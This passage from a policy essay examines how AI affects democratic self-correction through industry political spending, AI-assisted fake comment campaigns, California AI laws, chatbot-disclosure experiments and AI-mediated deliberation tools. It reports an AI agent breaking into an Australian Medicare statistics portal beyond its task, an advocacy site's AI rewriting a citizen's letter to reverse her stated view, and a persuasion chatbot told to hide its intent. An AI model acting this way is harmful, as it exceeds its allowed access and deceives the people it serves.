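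His defeat also drew strong objections from OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million donation, having already given the same amount that year. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again. OpenAI's staff had no formal power over their president's political giving, but the company depends on them, and they understand AI better than most voters do. Lindblom described this kind of mutual adjustment in the 1960s.

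The networks then largely withdrew from the general election. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reported that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In one such race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, trying to save the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treated the results as a rejection of the AI industry's donors. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI was not prominent, so a national swing against the president's party could explain much of the result.

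Election spending mainly affects the fifth link in the chain of self-correction, where groups press officials. It may be meant to frighten legislators rather than to change voters' views of AI. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the committees behind the spending had tried to intimidate politicians into "not sticking their necks out". If they succeeded, some bills would never be introduced, and vote counts would not show the effect.

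The donors also failed to buy reliable allies. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Still, a company needs fewer allies to block a law than to pass one. The network's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56.

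Voters had to consult federal election records to learn who funded Think Big, the committee that attacked Bores. Leading the Future's non-profit arm can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its donors. HR NEWS notes that the campaign for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage electric ones, and estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Items on the district board's agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails against this proposal before rejecting it by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025.

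The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not say who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive later denied that AI had written these letters, though he said other clients were using the company's AI to write theirs.

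Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district contacted 172 of the supposed senders and five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. If those five were a random sample of all the supposed senders, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably were not, since people who had never written might have been more likely to reply, out of alarm, or more likely to ignore the inquiry. But even 15 percent would mean about 3,000 false letters, hundreds of times the usual number of comments on any subject.

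Even genuine letters would have been weak evidence of public opinion. CiviClick said it had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates, so at most about 4 percent responded. Twenty thousand is about one in 850 of the people the district serves. Such a campaign could show the board that some residents objected and why, but not how many other residents agreed.

Some residents did not understand the proposal. About 250 people joined the board's meeting online or in person, and some opponents called the rules a mandate. Officials said this was wrong because people could still have bought gas appliances. Takemura writes that the gas company and its allies had spread misleading information. Klink blamed the district for failing to tell millions of people about the cost. Both could be right, and either way, many residents probably first heard about the issue from someone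 who wanted them to write a letter.

It is uncertain whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly had an influence. Klink boasted that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but as a consultant he had a commercial reason to say so. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, despite its title, lists other pressures on the board. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge penalties on gas appliances in court, and an appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The rules would have passed if two members had switched their votes, so any of these pressures could have been enough to defeat them.

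A California state senator introduced a bill soon after the newspaper's report in February 2026, and both chambers had passed it by the end of August. According to Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), Senate Bill 1159 prohibits people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use a chatbot to improve their own letters. If CiviClick's denial is true, however, the ban would not have covered the campaign that prompted it. The bill also did not undo the original harm. The air board had returned the heater rules to a committee and, in the spring of 2026, had no timetable for reconsidering them.

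A similar campaign supported an AI data centre in Coweta, Oklahoma. Blaze Media's opinion column *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse* (2026) reports that nearly 300 almost identical emails urged the city council to approve the project, including one in the name of a dead man. When the vice mayor replied to another supposed sender, the man said he opposed the project. Beale Infrastructure, the company behind the failed plan in Gardner, abandoned the Coweta project in March 2026. The fake emails may have hurt the company's case, although opposition was already intense.

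Neither campaign shows what AI adds, because people have long sent form letters and forged signatures. The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* describes a newer problem. An archival film researcher visited an advocacy group's website that offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, who was suing to stop a merger of two film studios. She typed one sentence thanking him for trying to block it. The site's AI wrote a letter in her name that described a spell of unemployment she had never mentioned and asked him to drop his opposition. She could read the draft before sending it and did not send it, but a less careful person might have. This is one account by a committed opponent of the merger, but it matters because the AI reversed a position the citizen had already formed.

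Officials may respond by paying less attention to everyone. The vice mayor of Vacaville, California, said that AI-generated requests for public records were slowing the city's replies to legitimate requests from residents. AI could therefore help people like those in Brighton ask for documents but also make them wait longer for a reply.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was testing the agent internally without the safeguards of its public products and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

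Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government later gave to parliament, to reconstruct who learned what.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, after reviewing old tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
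| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells an intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the responsible minister |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public, from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

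The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI says it did not know about the breach for about the first 54 days. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and the government took another 14 days to tell citizens. Officials needed some of those 14 days to check the claim and close the weakness. But the documents show they also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

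Parliament acted quickly once the public knew about the breach. According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), a Senate inquiry called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear. On 6 October, a separate parliamentary committee in Sydney heard an apology from Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

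That last admission shows a limit on self-correction that has little to do with how well citizens think. In Lindblom's theory, people who live with a harm notice it and complain. Here only the party that caused the harm knew of it, and even the most diligent Australian could not have discovered it, so better education or less biased news would have made no difference. Officials, legislators and voters could respond only once the harm was disclosed.

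The hearing also showed that the companies were setting the policy options. The government was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome it. A duty to report burdens a company much less than, for example, having to get permission to test agents on the open internet. In written submissions to the same committee, the two companies argued that Australia would have to change its copyright law to encourage investment in data centres and local training of AI models. Several government security bodies also wanted local training, to gain "access and influence" over leading AI systems. As Lindblom would have expected, a government that hopes to attract companies has to bargain with them even while investigating them.

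Demand for AI laws existed before the breach. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* records that Albanese had already announced national legislation for early 2027, emphasising water, energy and the siting of data centres. In the JWS Research poll, taken before the disclosure, more than twice as many Australians saw AI as a risk as saw it as an opportunity. The breach may make the laws stricter, but it will be hard to tell how much of any change it caused.

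### Other signs of correction

California's record is the clearest evidence that AI companies do not control how governments regulate them. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent audits of AI systems and create a register of auditors, so that companies would no longer be the only judges of their own products. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes that a law from the previous year already requires some developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise the alarm. On 30 September he signed further laws that forbid employers to rely on AI when deciding to fire someone and require written notice when AI causes mass layoffs, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

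Telling workers that a layoff is AI-related fixes an early problem in the process of correcting policy, because workers can't object to a cause they don't know about. It also helps them find one another, since everyone who lost a job for that reason would receive the same explanation.

On 29 September, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in an investigation of incidents involving its models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the investigation covers a breach by OpenAI's agents of systems at Hugging Face, an American technology company. In Washington, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help investigate AI system failures.

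Voters have also removed officials over AI's physical infrastructure. In Box Elder County, Utah, only about 2 percent of emails to county commissioners supported a huge proposed data centre, and two commissioners who had backed it lost their Republican primaries. In Calvert County, Maryland, Republican voters rejected all three commissioners who had signed secrecy agreements with data-centre companies. Both examples come from the Blaze Media column on Coweta, whose author sides with the opponents. If the account is right, voters punished officials over secrecy as well as over the projects. That is encouraging for public inquiry, because the first link cannot form when officials withhold information from voters.

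New laws and hearings are only the start of correction, though. An audit law reduces harm if auditors find problems and companies fix them, and most of these laws are too new for anyone to know whether that is happening.

### What the cases cannot settle

All of these disputes became known because something went visibly wrong or somebody powerful objected. The air district's staff grew suspicious because 20,000 emails was an implausibly large number, and Coweta's officials because they had received a letter in a dead man's name. A campaign that sent 60 varied and plausible letters might have succeeded without anyone investigating it. AI makes such variety easy to produce, so the cases that reporters uncover probably include too many clumsy campaigns and too few of the ones in which AI matters most.

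It is hard to tell whether political spending changes outcomes, even when the sums are public. Donors give to candidates they expect to win and to those who already agree with them, so a legislator's later vote for a donor's position proves little. Spending can also have effects that election results don't show. Leading the Future lost several expensive races, but a legislator who watched Bores lose might have abandoned a planned bill, leaving no public record.

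In most of these disputes, AI played a small or uncertain part as a source of information, a persuader or an aid to thinking. Lawyers and lobbyists fought over pre-emption by ordinary means, and the election reports do not separate AI-written messages from others. AI caused the breach of the Medicare portal, but chatbots had no known role in how Australians learned of it. Only the letter about the film merger clearly shows AI changing what a citizen was about to tell an official.

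The cases are more useful for finding where correction broke down. Colorado's law was weakened at the fifth link, under pressure from a lawsuit, and the Medicare breach stayed at the first link for almost three months. Reducing people's reliance on chatbots would not have helped in either case.

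## Trials of measures to protect or improve public inquiry

### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. Knowing this helps users resist persuasion only if it makes them read more carefully.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether it does. In the last week of July, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments. Everyone learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. About a third saw no other notice. Another third saw the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot. They had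 to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The rest saw the same badge with a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. They could also read those instructions, which included an order not to reveal that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who also read the chatbot's instructions. The experiment ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label with the instructions reduced estimated persuasion on all 60 policies.

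The label failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot. In all three groups, 98 to 99 percent correctly reported this, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. The chatbot's purpose was less obvious. People who read about that purpose were more likely to report looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thinking of information that contradicted them. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they had not just stopped paying attention.

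Looking for flaws is part of probing, so the fuller notice did more than make people stubborn. But it gave them no way to tell which of the chatbot's claims were wrong. People who can't check any of the claims may be sensible to discount them all, though they will then discount the true ones too. By Lindblom's standard, the notice protects the competition of ideas from a hidden advocate but doesn't add an opposing argument.

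The halving may not carry over to a campaign that never asked its chatbot to hide anything, because its notice would be less damning. The fuller notice disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its order to conceal the goal all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices. On the other hand, real voters can close the window as soon as they read one. Only 15 of the 1,025 participants who reached either notice quit before the chat began, but the researchers were paying them to finish.

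A more serious problem is that the researchers wrote the notice, whereas in real life the campaign would have to. If two opposing campaigns use the same chatbot and only one admits its purpose, the honest one moves each listener by about 6 points and the other by about 13. Disclosure also hurts the honest campaign's reputation, since participants who read the fuller notice found its methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Campaigns that want to hide their intent will therefore do so unless someone can catch them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, and suggest the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors, as a better model than Article 50. An auditor could compare a company's notice with the instructions on its servers, but a covert operation that runs a small model on its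 own computers would be much harder to inspect.

A notice of intent also would not reveal a company's influence over its own general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot favours light regulation because of how the company trained it, there may be no instruction to disclose. Article 50 may still help where people can't tell whether they are dealing with AI. The experiment covered live chats and did not test labels on AI-written social media posts.

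### Checking claims in public

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes that correct a post or add context. X displays a note once people who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 that found Community Notes and volunteer fact-checking in Taiwan effective at identifying low-quality information.

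A note puts a competing account beside the original claim, as Lindblom wanted. But the rating rule hinders this on the most divisive subjects, because a correct note stays hidden if raters on one side refuse to call it helpful. The rule works better for correcting a false statistic about a data centre's water use than for a dispute over who should own the profits from AI.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could help people find sources for their notes or combine several dissenting notes into one. The research they cite on effectiveness covers checking by volunteers, so it can't show how well AI-written notes would work. More notes would also mean more work for the people who rate them. If writers and raters relied on the same AI model, an error the model misses could get past both groups. Crowds also can't correct what a chatbot says in a private conversation, because nobody else sees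 it.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Other researchers have tried to improve discussion itself. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain with 5,734 people, usually in groups of five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

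1. Each member privately writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the winning drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
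6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The system uses rankings so that members can't gain influence by exaggerating how much they dislike a draft. But rankings ignore how much members care. If three of five members slightly prefer one draft to another, the preferred draft wins that comparison even if the other two members find it intolerable. Those two have to rely on their criticisms in the next round.

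The criticisms changed the statements. Members with the minority view made up 29 percent of a divided group on average. By the study's measure of meaning, their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent in the revised one. Participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. They also preferred revisions that used the criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so the order of the statements doesn't fully explain the result.

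### What the groups agreed on

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they wrote only first statements, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, writing a statement in seconds while people needed several minutes.

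The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

The mediation may matter more than the AI, because in an exploratory analysis, opinions converged in much the same way when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement. AI's main contribution may therefore be to make mediation, an old technique, cheap.

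The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. It met for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. There was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that a bias in the machine's statements had caused these shifts. However, the assembly heard no experts and had no stage for establishing facts, and the machine cannot check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may get a well-written statement that repeats its error.

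Later research gives reasons for caution about AI mediation in general. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase consensus, yet participants consistently preferred having one. They mostly said it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people had taken part more equally. The studies also found measurable steering in the AI-facilitated discussions. These findings do not refute the British results, because dividing money is a different task from writing a group statement. They do show that the 56 percent preference is weak evidence that everyone got a fair hearing, and the measured weight of minority opinions is better evidence.

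Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which reviews work on AI and deliberation, warns that certain groups are significantly less willing to accept AI as a mediator. If those groups stayed away, an AI-run assembly could become less representative even if it treated all its participants fairly. Participants may also be treated unequally. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that language models may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English. If so, these people's predicted votes would be partly wrong, and they would probably never know.

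### Agreement as a measure of success

Several critics object that the Habermas Machine's designers built it to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers had decided democracy's goal was consensus "before anyone logged on". *Towards Automating Deliberation?* makes a similar criticism and adds that the machine confines participation to a private space. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

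Lindblom would have shared the worry, since he saw agreement on grand issues as a possible symptom of impairment. But the British researchers reasonably reply that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and a member may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. In one set of surveys, participants reported no change in their views in 60 percent of the rounds, so most were not simply giving in to the group.

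In two-thirds of those rounds, though, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original words did. Some may have found a consideration they had overlooked, and others may have liked the smoother prose. Endorsements and rankings can't show which reason applied, because neither requires a participant to describe an option she rejected. The researchers also set the agenda by generating the questions with a language model and removing those likely to provoke offensive comments, so participants could respond to the questions but not replace them.

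Designers could use the same technology to preserve disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and others on selecting several statements that together represent a group's opinions in proportion. It also contrasts the Habermas Machine with Polis, an online tool that maps where people disagree. A council that received four statements, each with the share of residents behind it, would learn more about the competition of ideas than one that received a single compromise. This matters more as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that a system seeking approval from thousands of people might produce bland statements with little substance. Their experiments had at most five people per group.

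*Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people still have to read, write and come back, which limits how many will take part. This would save time, but it would remove what Lindblom valued most, since people often discover what they want by having to answer somebody else. A representative that works from a person's existing opinions can't make that discovery for her.

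### Public forums and the decisions they were meant to influence

A forum contributes to self-correction only if someone with power acts differently because of it. Organizers more often report how many people took part or how opinions changed than whether this happened.

| Forum | Subject | Who took part | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | How chatbots should behave | 393 Americans | Opinions on 34 proposals before and after discussion |
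| Habermas Machine assembly, 2023 | Nine British political questions | 200 Britons | Some evidence of shifts on five questions |
| "What do you think, Finland?", 2024 | A national consultation | More than 18,000 people | Number of participants |
| Waves, in the London borough of Camden | Adult social care | More than 1,200 residents, then 41 of them | Priorities and ideas for later stages |

The figures for Meta come from Hewitt and colleagues, who used the forum's results to judge chatbots' influence. Meta's forum is the only one in the table that was about AI. Meta would not have needed anyone's permission to act on the results. Changes in the participants' opinions can't show whether they had any influence on Meta, but a list of the proposals it adopted or rejected, with reasons, would.

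Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) summarises a study of 50 uses of AI for public participation in 22 countries, including the Finnish consultation. The foundation conducted the study with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time staff needed to analyse written responses to a consultation. That could help residents if officials use the time to read difficult responses more closely, but it could also make consultations cheaper without making them any harder to ignore.

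Waves, the Camden trial, is more closely tied to a decision because the council is a partner. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed care. Organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the British think tank that runs the trial, describes it at a stage when the wider public was still responding to the group's ideas. There were not yet any final recommendations for the council to accept or reject.

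None of the four results in the table is a changed decision. Forums can still affect decisions, since Tessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that France, Canada and Iceland, among others, had used large citizens' assemblies to make important national decisions. Interest in using them for AI is growing, and Frazier interviewed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about the idea in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026). But better software can't commit decision-makers to respond. Weinberg thinks AI could allow tens of thousands of people to deliberate together, but argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026) that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such a process well.

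### Temporary panels and enduring publics

A further objection, drawn from the argument for enduring publics, is that a panel has already disbanded by the time a council shelves its report. Its members have no organisation, money or regular meeting at which to plan a response, whereas a union or residents' association can raise the matter again the following month.

The two sides of this debate draw opposite lessons from the reform of kidney allocation in the United States. Tessler and colleagues, who open their 2026 paper with the reform, admire it. They say its only serious limitation was that it took 20 years, and they ask whether AI could make such deliberation efficient. For those who emphasise enduring publics, the long process was part of the achievement. A machine could have drafted the compromise in seconds, but people who had not taken part in the argument might have had less reason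 to put up with the result.

This objection applies especially to the Habermas Machine because its participants never speak to one another. People may write privately what they would not say aloud, but the system's designers accept that participants miss the chance to build relationships. When Demos tried audio-only conversations in Camden, several participants would have preferred to see each other, and Demos concluded that video mattered for building relationships.

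Panels have the advantage of reaching people whom lasting groups miss, because a random draw does not depend on who has the time or confidence to join. King (2026), in *Prove pratiche di democrazia*, describes arriving at the Brussels regional parliament with a high-school student who was there to spend the weekend discussing the city's waste with a few dozen other randomly selected people. The student had never done anything like it. A panel of strangers is also less likely to avoid a question out of loyalty.

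The two can also do different jobs, with a panel helping people work out what they want, the third link in the chain of self-correction, and a lasting group pressing officials at the fifth. This division of work succeeds only if such groups take up the panel's findings. They have little reason to do so when the panel disagrees with them, so a compromise that no organised group wants may have nobody to defend it.

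### Help for groups with less power

If pressure has to come from lasting groups, AI that helps the weaker ones might do more for self-correction than AI that runs panels. Researchers have hardly studied this, and have written much more about how AI could support new kinds of assembly than about what it does for unions, parties and movements.

The review by the OECD and Bertelsmann Stiftung has a similar emphasis. It sorts the uses of AI into nine types, including translation, transcription, moderation and chatbots that answer citizens' questions. Several could help people with little time or command of the official language take part in a process that somebody else has organised. But a tenants' group that wants to object to a rent-setting algorithm also needs to find other affected tenants, obtain documents and answer the landlord's experts.

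The most relevant trials tested individuals rather than groups. In the California ballot experiment, a chatbot helped voters find answers deep in an official guide, and it would probably do the same for a union official reading a draft law. Evidence of such help would not show whether the union won anything, so a useful trial would have to measure what the group achieved as well as what its members learned.

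By Lindblom's standard, this kind of help has an advantage over a machine that writes group statements because it does not require the union and the employer to agree. If the union finds a harm the employer left out of its account, the public hears an argument it would otherwise have missed, even if the dispute intensifies.
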